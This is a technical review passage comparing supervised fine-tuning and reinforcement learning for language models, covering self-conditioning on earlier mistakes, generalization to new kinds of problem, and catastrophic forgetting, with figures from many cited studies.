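We would expect exposure bias to cause self-conditioning, but a model with no exposure bias might behave the same way. Documents that contain one arithmetic slip tend to contain more, so a model that had learned its training text perfectly would assign a higher probability to further mistakes after the first. Sinha and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation and connect the effect with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at in-context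 learning, which would explain why size didn't help.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Pigeonholing* that models copy the mistakes they read. They gave seven small models questions from GPQA-Diamond, with a randomly chosen wrong option already in the history as the model's own earlier answer. When that option had appeared ten times, it accounted for 75 to 99% of wrong answers, depending on the model. If the history had no influence, the figure would be about a third, because each question has three wrong options. Wrong earlier answers also affected stronger models, cutting the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of geometry problems by an average of 37%.

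A mistake can also persist without causing new ones. In Serval (2026), *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and thinking turned off numbered each record in a long list. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval changed one of the model's answers so that the count was 10 too high, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Sinha and colleagues' measure would score every later step as correct, since the model kept adding one. Reminding the model of the exact true count before each message corrected all 20 runs within two steps.

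Sinha and colleagues' results are consistent with exposure bias from SFT but don't establish it as the cause. The Qwen3 and Gemma models went through several kinds of training, not only SFT, and the researchers planted the errors in these histories.

### Why thinking helped

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why thinking models resisted the edited histories. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the likeliest continuation. Alternatively, the models may be protected by reasoning afresh each turn, because the chat software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns. The traces they inspected did not refer to earlier answers, which a model does not need if it recomputes the total from the dictionary. Thinking models may also have learned to check their work from traces that contain corrections.

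Some of the paper's smaller experiments favour the fresh start. A Gemma model without thinking kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and it did better with shorter windows. Telling models to recheck their totals helped Gemma models early on, but the extra text soon filled their context. The thinking Qwen3 models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it.

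In another experiment, Gemma models wrote out their working without a thinking mode and still self-conditioned. This doesn't establish that the lack of reinforcement learning was the cause, because the models also had their earlier working in the history. It had to stay there because they stopped writing out their working when it was removed.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested thinking models on a task where the earlier work is harder to ignore. They put one or two wrong solutions to a problem into the prompt and told the model to check them before writing its own. One of the tasks was the Game of 24, which asks for an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers to make 24. The percentages of correct answers on 653 puzzles included:

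| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 80 | 57 | 52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78 | 43 | 25 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78 | 42 | 39 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 41 | 16 | 8 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 35 | 5 | 3 |

Qwen3-32B belongs to the family that had withstood a history full of wrong answers in the running-sum task, but here a single wrong draft lowered its accuracy by 35 points. The new solutions also resembled the wrong drafts in structure. Accuracy generally fell even when the prompt explicitly labeled the draft as wrong. The strongest models were much less affected. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy by at most about six points.

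Most of these drafts came from other models, but Cheng and colleagues also repeatedly fed GPT-OSS-20B its own latest solution. Its accuracy gradually declined, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts improved with more attempts.

Reinforcement learning and a thinking mode are evidently not enough by themselves to make a model immune to its own mistakes. The most likely explanation for the immunity that Sinha and colleagues saw is that the model could start fresh, since their task let it disregard its old answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues told the model to read them.

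Reinforcement learning can still help if the training includes mistakes. Nam and colleagues tested a small Qwen2.5 model on questions about what people in a story think and feel, with three wrong answers already in the history. It scored 40% before training, 48.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 69% after reinforcement learning with wrong answers added to the training prompts. But this training did not reliably make models better at correcting their own failed attempts.

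### Mistakes inside a trace

Starting fresh doesn't help when the mistake is in the trace the model is still writing. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this case by altering one step in traces that had led to correct answers and having the model continue from there. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45% of cases, openly corrected the error in 27%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%. If the model never recovered from errors, as the quadratic bound assumes, the last figure would be 100%.

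A longer stretch of bad reasoning does more harm. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), a model's accuracy fell from 50.3% to 38.3% when it had to continue from the first 30% of a failed attempt. Training the model to continue from such openings reduced the drop to between 3.3 and 6.5 points, but the model then benefited a little less from correct openings.

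Shen and colleagues argue that under ordinary SFT a model never learns to recover from failure. They don't test this, and the claim is too strong for a model that learned some checking before SFT or whose demonstrations include corrections. The R1-distilled models in the table are relevant because DeepSeek trained them by SFT on traces from its larger R1 model, without reinforcement learning. They lost a larger share of their accuracy than the other models, but they are also the smallest and weakest. The Nemotron models held up best, and Cheng and colleagues mention training on reasoning traces as a possible reason.

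Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of SFT alone in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They fine-tuned three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. They trained one version of each model on clean traces. For the other version, they planted one to four errors in a fifth of the traces, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then the correct step. They excluded the wrong steps from the loss so the model would learn to correct errors without learning to make them.

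Wu and colleagues then had the second version continue from traces that stopped just after an error. On Sudoku, the Qwen model detected 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural errors, which were made by the version trained on clean traces. On multiplication, it detected 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of the failures it repeated the original mistake. Overall accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication, and by about 10 points on Sudoku for two of the three models.

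This may be because a natural error is plausible to the model at that point in that problem, so it could look right on a second reading too, whereas a randomly planted error usually looks wrong. Poor imitation of natural errors doesn't explain the result, at least for multiplication, where the planting procedure could reproduce more than 95% of them exactly.

The versions trained on clean traces showed no ability to correct errors, but the test counted a correction only if the model first wrote the set phrase admitting a mistake, which clean traces never contain. The result therefore doesn't directly support Shen and colleagues. A fairer test would give a model the same faulty prefixes before and after SFT on clean traces, and count how often it still reaches the right answer. None of these studies made that comparison.

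## Does fine-tuning on demonstrations carry over to new kinds of problem?

A model can fail under prompt shift, a change in the kind of problem, even if it has made no earlier mistakes. A common summary of the evidence is that SFT memorizes while reinforcement learning (RL) generalizes.

### A card game with a new rule

The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which tested an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. The first is the Game of 24, played with cards instead of numbers. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in testing, and the prompts included the rule each time. In the second task, the model follows directions through city streets. It was trained on turns given by compass point ("northeast") and tested on turns given relative to the way it was facing ("slightly left").

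Chu and colleagues began every run in the main comparison with some SFT, then either continued SFT on an expert's answers or switched to RL, using the same amount of computation for each. With the new card values, the starting model solved 11.5% of hands. More SFT lowered this to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 15.0%. With the new kind of turn, more SFT lowered the share of correct navigation steps from 80.8% to 1.3%, while RL raised it to 91.8%. Versions of both tasks with images showed the same pattern. Under the original rules, SFT did about as well as RL except in the card game with images, where SFT never got much above 30%.

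"Generalizes" overstates the card game result, since the RL model still failed on 85% of hands. RL's advantage was larger in a test that kept the rules but changed the surroundings. The models were trained on routes in New York and tested in nine cities around the world. RL raised the success rate from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. The test has only 18 routes, so SFT's decline is a difference of one route.

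RL still depended on SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the card game without SFT, every run failed because the base model's output was rambling and the grader could not find an answer to reward. A little SFT stabilized the output format, but after too much SFT, RL could not restore the accuracy of a navigation model that had already fallen below 1% under the new rule. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which SFT before RL helped mainly when the base model was weak and could harm a strong one.

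Chu and colleagues also tried demonstrations that included wrong attempts and feedback on them. Performance under the new rule still declined, and they attributed the decline to SFT itself. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the training data instead. Every training prompt in the card game stated the same rule, so a model could ignore the rule and still reproduce the demonstrations.

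Lin and colleagues trained two models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with moves that were always named up, down, left and right. When the test prompts gave the moves new names, both models scored zero. But when they kept the new names in the prompt and graded the answers by the old ones, the models scored 90% and 93%. The models could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the instructions to use the new names. Training with random words as the names of the moves raised scores on unseen names to between 84% and 92%.

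In the card game, varying the rule during training was not enough. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on answers without reasoning, solved 64% of hands when face cards counted as 5, up from zero, but only 6% under Chu and colleagues' test rule. It did no better on hands with number cards from 14 to 19, so the obstacle seems to be numbers above 10, which its training never included. Adding reasoning traces to the demonstrations largely removed that obstacle. The model then solved 86% of hands under the same test rule, and 89% when the prompts were also varied, compared with 76% for RL. However, the traces came from another model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same game.

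### From mathematics to other subjects

A new value for the king is a small change. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked at a larger one. They tested more than 20 reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning (science, medicine, coding and planning), and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Their Transferability Index compares the gains:

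$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tasks}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}.$$

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% and its other scores rise by 10%, the index is 20. A negative index means the other scores fell.

All nine SFT models in their comparison of training methods had a negative index on tasks that need little reasoning. Eight of the nine had a positive index on other reasoning tasks, although RL models usually scored higher. The comparison is also uneven, because seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that already followed instructions well, while the RL models started from base models, which had less of that skill to lose.

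Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with one base model, Qwen3-14B, and 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger Qwen3 model wrote the traces, and they kept those with correct answers. For RL, they rewarded correct answers. The average over four tests of reasoning outside mathematics rose from 30% to 45% with SFT and to 51% with RL. (The paper prints 60% for RL, but its four scores average 51%.) Even in this experiment, SFT on mathematics carried over to some other subjects. It gained a great deal in planning, where it finished slightly ahead of RL, and 13 points on GPQA-Diamond, but lost 8 points in coding and 3 on medical questions.

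### The dip and the recovery

Huan and colleagues ran SFT for only one and a half passes over the data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, asked whether experiments like this stop too early. They trained the same base model for eight passes, or 640 updates, on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with a long trace whose final answer a program had verified.

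At first the model got worse. After 20 updates, its score had fallen to 29% on GPQA-Diamond and from 38% to 16% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Its average answer to a MATH500 problem had grown from 1,100 tokens to 22,700. The model had learned to produce long reasoning before it learned to use that reasoning to reach an answer. As training went on, the answers shrank to about 5,300 tokens and the scores recovered. By the end, the model's score had risen from 14.7% to 66.0% on AIME24 (the 2024 contest) and from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond. (Other tables in the paper give the starting GPQA score as 41.8%.) The same training also made the model more likely to answer harmful requests.

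The dip recurred with three random seeds, a different teacher and a constant learning rate, so it was not specific to one schedule. The next table shows these results alongside those of Huan and colleagues, who used 47,000 problems. All figures are percentages.

| Problems | Training | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 | None | 13 | 43 | 30 | 69 |
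| 47,000 | SFT, 1.5 passes | 52 | 56 | 22 | 42 |
| 47,000 | RL | 56 | 58 | 41 | 70 |
| 20,480 | None | 15 | 44 | 38 | 64 |
| 20,480 | SFT, 1 pass | 44 | 45 | 42 | 54 |
| 20,480 | SFT, 8 passes | 66 | 63 | 55 | 69 |
| 20,480 | RL | 20 | 51 | 44 | 66 |

After one pass through the demonstrations, fine-tuning had produced a large gain in mathematics, almost none in science and a loss in following instructions. After seven more passes, the conclusions from all three tests outside mathematics were different.

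Training length does not fully explain the difference, though. Huan and colleagues' one and a half passes come to about 138 updates. Between 80 and 160 updates, Ren and colleagues' model scored 42 to 48% in coding and 58 to 62% on IFEval, compared with 22% and 42% in Huan and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that the two teams graded answers differently. Ren and colleagues delete the reasoning before grading IFEval. If a grader leaves it in, long reasoning will break almost any length limit or ban on commas.

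Results on another test, HaluEval, support the same conclusion. Its yes-or-no questions are about whether a text contains false information, so random guessing would score about 50%. Huan and colleagues report 2% after SFT, which suggests that the grader failed to extract most of the answers. Ren and colleagues report 76% after one pass.

The two RL results differ even more, at 56% and 20% on AIME24 from the same base model. Ren and colleagues caution that RL is sensitive to reward design, and that they matched the number of updates but not the total computation. Their SFT model beat their RL model on all five reasoning tests, but their RL run was too weak for this to show much about RL at its best. Neither team compared eight passes of SFT with a strong RL run on the same problems with the same grader.

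### Repetition and the content of the traces

Longer training might help because the model sees each trace several times, or only because it gets more updates. Ren and colleagues separated the two by fixing the number of updates at 640 and the batch size at 32. One model made eight passes over about 2,500 examples, and another made one pass over all 20,480. The model trained on repeated examples scored much higher, with 62% against 48% on AIME24 and 60% against 47% on GPQA-Diamond. If SFT only led to memorization, we would expect the smaller, repeated set to transfer worse. Variety still helped, since eight passes over the full set, in larger batches, did better than either. But with 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate, scores fell on most tests, including mathematics.

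They also varied the training data and kept the eight-pass schedule:

| Training data | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 44 | 38 |
| Mathematics, long traces | 66 | 63 | 55 |
| The same without the thinking | 17 | 48 | 40 |
| NuminaMath | 14 | 38 | 20 |
| Countdown, long traces | 42 | 53 | 44 |
| Coding, long traces | 60 | 63 | 67 |

NuminaMath has the same questions as the first set, but people wrote its solutions, which are short and often skip steps. Training on them lowered all three scores. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' poor quality, because the short solutions in the row above, which a Qwen3 model wrote, did not have this effect. The data-model gap could also be responsible, since a Qwen3 teacher's wording is probably closer to a Qwen3 student's own than the wording of many different people is. This experiment cannot separate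 the two causes. Either way, earlier studies of SFT often used NuminaMath for training, so they may have underrated the method.

Countdown is almost the same game as the one Chu and colleagues used, except that the target need not be 24. SFT on bare answers in their game left a model unable to handle a new value for the king, whereas SFT on long Countdown traces nearly tripled the score on a mathematics contest. The traces contain little mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial, checking and backtracking, and Ren and colleagues infer that these procedures are what transfers. The results from coding traces support this inference, since SFT on them raised the AIME24 score to 60% without any mathematics problems.

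It is less clear whether the model learned the procedures from the traces or already had them and learned to use them. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. This suggests that SFT may mainly teach a format, in this case the habit of working at length before answering.

### When the student is too weak

If the traces mostly bring out abilities that a model already has, a weak model should gain little from them. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same mathematics traces. Its score fell from 59% to 56% on MATH500 and from 14% to 9% on GPQA-Diamond, and stayed at about 5% on AIME24. But its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 22% to 34%.

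The small model never got past the long-winded stage. Its AIME24 answers averaged 29,900 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768. On one problem it found the right candidates early, then repeated the same check dozens of times until it reached the limit. Ren and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the small model and the 14-billion-parameter model gave to the tokens of 11 training traces. The larger model's advantage was mostly on words like "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", where the reasoning draws a conclusion or changes direction. The small model had learned the calculations better than the decisions about what to try next. This looks like a failure of realizability, since the small model seems unable to represent the teacher.

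Size is only a rough guide to whether a model is strong enough. InternLM2.5, with 20 billion parameters, is larger than Qwen3-14B but was much weaker at mathematics before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the Countdown traces raised its MATH500 score by less than one point, compared with 14 points for Qwen3-14B.

### As much data as reinforcement learning

RL usually trains on more answers than SFT because it samples several for every problem. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to equalize the number of answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 sets of other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%.

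SFT on about 15,000 correct answers, one per problem, performed worse than RL. Answers from the RL-trained version of the same model worked better than answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B. SFT came close to RL with 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had used, and matched it with 138,000 correct and wrong answers, again as many as RL had used. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers help because many of their steps are sound. SFT beat RL when trained on the best set of 138,000 answers, with 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B.

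Their explanation is that a larger set contains more examples of unusual solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in the answers, and it found 138, most of them rare. Models trained on larger sets used the rare methods more often in other subjects and solved more questions with them.

A theorem about a very simple network loosely supports this idea. Each question has K valid methods, and the network already links each method to its answer. RL rewards every correct answer equally, so the network learns all K methods. SFT favours the methods that are common in the demonstrations. On test questions that only one method can solve, SFT does as well as RL if that method makes up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations, but it succeeds at most half the time if the share is 1/K or less. For 100 methods, the two thresholds are about 22% and 1%. The theorem doesn't explain why more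 data helped, because a larger sample contains more examples of a rare method but the method's share stays roughly the same.

Answer format may account for some of RL's lead in these tests too. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, Hou and colleagues measured 9% for the untrained model, while Ren and colleagues measured 35% for the same model. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem, Hou and colleagues measured 1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the model probably didn't present its answers in a form the grader could parse.

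Together with Lin and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that the SFT loss itself does not prevent a model from generalizing. But in both studies, most or all of the traces behind the best results came from a model that had already been trained with RL. We don't yet know whether demonstrations written without RL would carry over as well. NuminaMath's human solutions did badly, but they skip so many steps that they are a poor test of what careful human demonstrations could do.

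## Why does fine-tuning on demonstrations erode skills the model already had?

SFT on mathematics demonstrations alone can make a model worse at writing code and obeying word limits. Researchers call a severe decline of this kind catastrophic forgetting. It can happen because the SFT loss covers only the demonstrated tokens, while all the model's skills depend on the same parameters. An update that makes a demonstrated answer more probable also shifts the probabilities of many other outputs, and no term in the loss counteracts those shifts.

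If this is right, forgetting should depend on how far the model drifts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested this by comparing SFT with RL.

### The same new skill at different costs

The researchers taught a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or call software tools, and taught a robot-control model to pick up a can. SFT and RL used the same prompts. Stronger models wrote the mathematics and chemistry demonstrations, and the researchers kept only correct answers. For the language models, RL used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

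Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention each method achieved at the same level of new-task performance. They measured retention on six benchmarks of older skills, such as general knowledge, coding and instruction following (IFEval). Comparing one run of each method would have proved little, because a run that learns more of the new task may also forget more.

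As the new skill improved, the older skills hardly changed with RL but declined with SFT. The decline was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains in the new skill came with substantial losses in the older ones. In chemistry and tool use, SFT did limited harm at first and much more as it approached its highest scores on the new task. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off in chemistry, so size alone did not remove it.

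### Distance as a predictor

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method caused it. The best one was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right],$$

where π₀ is the starting model, π the fine-tuned model, and τ the distribution of prompts in the new task. Developers can compute this during training without testing a single old skill.

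The cleanest evidence comes from a toy experiment. A small network that could already classify pictures of clothes was trained to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, both "0" and "4" were correct. RL rewarded every valid digit, while SFT used arbitrary labels, such as 0 for all even digits and 1 for all odd ones. RL caused less forgetting at the same accuracy. But when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL, the runs from both methods fell on one curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the network's weights accounted for 34 to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

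KL and forgetting could still track each other this closely if something else caused both. To check, Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on the correct labels closest to the starting network's own predictions. This caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. Training with the SFT loss can therefore preserve existing skills well if the demonstrations are close enough to what the model already does.

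### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Suppose a model solves the baker's problem line by line in 30% of its attempts, solves it with algebra in 10%, and gets it wrong in the other 60%. RL samples these attempts and reinforces the correct ones, so it tends towards 75% line by line and 25% algebra. If all the demonstrations use algebra, SFT tends towards 100% algebra. At these limits both policies are always right, but the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one is log(1/0.4) = 0.92 for RL and log(1/0.1) = 2.30 for SFT.

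Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no policy that is always correct can have a lower KL divergence from the original model than one that keeps the correct answers in their original relative proportions. Under idealized conditions, repeated RL updates lead to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the theorem explains why RL tends to stay close to the original model but doesn't guarantee that it will. The theorem also concerns KL(π‖π₀), where π is the trained policy and π₀ the original model, while the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), although the two predicted it almost equally well in the toy experiment.

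RL differs from SFT in more than the source of its answers, because it also learns from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two differences on the chemistry task with four methods:

| Source of answers | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Other models, fixed in advance | SFT | SimPO |
| The current model, sampled afresh | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |

SimPO is a form of preference optimization, which makes a right answer more probable relative to a wrong one. 1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the current model's own correct answers, so it uses no negative feedback. In retaining earlier skills, 1–0 Reinforce behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. At least on this one task, then, the better retention came from fresh samples rather than negative feedback.

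A wide gap between the data and the model should also make forgetting worse, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers some support. SFT on traces from a large Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model. But the Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions, so it also had more skills to forget.

### The puzzle of forward KL

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same contrast in four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on instructions like those in IFEval, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, or on Countdown, then measured the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, including mathematics and two safety tests. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote the SFT demonstrations. The results for the two larger students, in percentage points, were:

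| Student | Trained on | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

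A negative loss means a slight improvement. RL here included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but removing the penalty made little difference except when Llama models were trained on IFEval.

This is the opposite of what the two directions of KL would suggest. SFT minimizes forward KL, whereas RL with a drift penalty minimizes the reverse KL to an ideal policy,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

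where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Because forward KL is mode-covering and reverse KL is mode-seeking, we might expect SFT to keep old skills and RL to lose them.

Chen and colleagues ran a simulation in which points on a number line stand for possible outputs. The ideal distribution has a large peak at −3 for old skills and a smaller one at 3.5 for the new task. They first used a single bell curve as the model, starting it over the old peak. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. The usual intuition that reverse KL forgets more was therefore correct for a single curve.

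They then gave the model two curves, a large one near the old peak and a small one at 0.5, partway to the new task. They consider this closer to a real language model, which can already do many things. Reverse KL moved the small curve to 3.5 and left the large one mostly intact. Forward KL reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12. Its training samples all came from around 3.5, more than four standard deviations from the centre of the small curve. To make those samples more probable, training stretched the small curve and gave it a larger share of the total probability, which left less for the old skills.

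Minimizing forward KL trains a model to assign probability to whatever is in the data. In the simulation, as in ordinary fine-tuning, the data came only from the new task, so this did not protect the old skills.

The advantage of reverse KL also depended on the new task's peak being close to the small curve. When Chen and colleagues moved that peak further away, reverse KL began to damage the old peak too. A language model does not have a separate, movable curve for each skill, so the simulation illustrates a possible mechanism but can't confirm that it occurs in language models.

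In real models, SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each training pass, SFT reached a similar score on the target task with little or no forgetting.

### A company assistant

An assistant that Thinking Machines trained on its internal documents is a practical example of the harm forgetting can do. The starting model, Qwen3-8B, followed instructions well but could only guess the answers to questions about the company. Thinking Machines trained it either on the documents alone or on a mix of documents and 30% general chat, with chat responses generated by Qwen3-8B.

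| Model | Company questions | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then restoration | 41% | 83% |

The chat data protected most of the model's ability to follow instructions but reduced its knowledge somewhat. No mixture kept the original IFEval score. Thinking Machines also tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The model learned less about the company and still lost some of its earlier skills.

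To restore the lost behaviour, they used on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. This brought the IFEval score back to 83%. The score on company questions also rose, even though this stage didn't use the company documents, apparently because the model could express its new knowledge better once it behaved like an assistant again.

### Learning from its own samples

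The most surprising result from Thinking Machines is that even SFT on a model's own text can make it worse. They sampled responses from Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned the same model on them, unedited. The data-model gap was as small as possible, and the average update at the start should have been zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=0.$$

Yet its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update).

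One proposed explanation is sampling noise. Suppose the model starts a sentence with "Subtract" half the time and "Remove" the other half. A batch of ten of its own samples may contain six of one and four of the other, and SFT on that batch then nudges the model towards 60–40. After that update the dataset is off-policy, and errors can build up as they do when the model trains on text it didn't generate.

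This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Training on a very large dataset sampled from the original model would move a drifting model back toward the original, because the forward KL from the original is lowest when the two are identical. Random differences between batches therefore probably matter as much as the age of the data. A higher learning rate amplifies these differences, which fits the finding that the decline levelled off as the learning rate fell, although the lost performance did not return. On-policy distillation avoids this source of noise because it scores each token by the difference between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities, which is zero when the two models agree.

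### Are the old skills gone?

A skill that can be restored so easily was probably not erased by training. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that much of it survives. Small transformers learned an artificial grammar, then underwent SFT on examples that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text that followed the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact for much longer. Tests on natural language gave similar results.

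RL can restore lost abilities too. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated Chu and colleagues' card game and tested the model throughout training, not only at the end. On the new card values, a Llama model's performance peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and then declined. Its loss on hands under the original rule kept falling, so the usual check for overfitting did not reveal the decline. RL recovered much of what SFT had lost, but performance never exceeded the early peak.

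RL also worked only from SFT checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200. Jin and colleagues explain that RL needs a mixture of successes and failures to learn from, and in this range the model solved roughly 40 to 80% of hands under the original rule. Their result weakens the claim that RL teaches models to generalize while SFT cannot. However, the comparison is biased toward SFT because they found SFT's peak by testing on the new rule, which a developer normally could not do.

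They also looked for the damage in the model's weight matrices. Any matrix can be split into a set of directions (singular vectors) and the strength of each direction (singular values). SFT barely changed the strengths, and resetting them made almost no difference. Resetting some of the directions to their values at the peak restored performance on the new rule in Llama, though the effect was smaller in Qwen.

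### Distance, sampling or learning rate?

The KL account fits less well outside the experiments that produced it. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting, so KL accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. RL had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting, but KL did not reliably predict which versions of SFT caused more forgetting. For a small Qwen model trained on MMLU, for example, training on demonstrations from the larger Llama model produced about three times the KL of training on the Qwen model's own answers (9.2 against 3.0) but slightly less forgetting (11.9 points against 14.0). Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, which may explain some of the scatter.

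Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case where RL retained more than SFT despite a larger KL. They identified the attention heads, components that move information between tokens, that a small Qwen model relied on for chemistry questions. The model still relied on 52% of those heads after SFT and 68% after RL. This is only weak evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues' rule, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one. They also applied RL to the model that had already been through SFT, so RL may have repaired some of the damage.

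Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) pose a more serious challenge to the claim that retention requires on-policy data. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, they reran Chen and colleagues' worst case, a Llama model trained on MMLU, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. SFT then matched RL's gain with essentially no forgetting. On a tool-use task, similar changes lowered performance on the new skill by about 1 point but reduced the loss of old skills by about 9 points. Many earlier studies either used fixed settings or chose them by performance on the new task alone, which can make SFT look much more destructive than it needs to be.

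Gentler training was not enough for every task. SFT gained only 7.3 points on American bar exam questions when Joshi and colleagues capped its losses elsewhere at 3 points. An on-policy method that learns from the same demonstrations gained 18.5. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026), SFT with a low learning rate still lowered general performance by about 8 points at three model sizes, and a method that directly limited drift preserved more of it.

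A low learning rate can even erode skills more if training stops early. Ren and colleagues' model scored 41% on IFEval after one pass over their mathematics traces at a fifth of their usual learning rate, compared with 54% at the usual rate. Training on these traces makes the model long-winded at first, and the slower run had probably not yet recovered from this.

Joshi and colleagues' results are compatible with drift as the cause of forgetting, since smaller updates may keep the model closer to its starting behaviour. Changes in the weights did not distinguish their harmful runs from their harmless ones, but weight changes also predicted forgetting poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy experiment. A more informative test would compare KL on the new task across SFT runs that improve equally on that task but forget very different amounts.

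## Does it help to train on text the model could have written itself?

If fine-tuning erodes old skills because the demonstrations are unlike what the model would write, developers could change the demonstrations or how strongly the model learns from the parts it would be unlikely to write. Several methods do this while keeping the SFT loss or a similar one. They rest on the assumption that text close to the model's own is better to learn from.

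### Wrong answers that taught more than right ones

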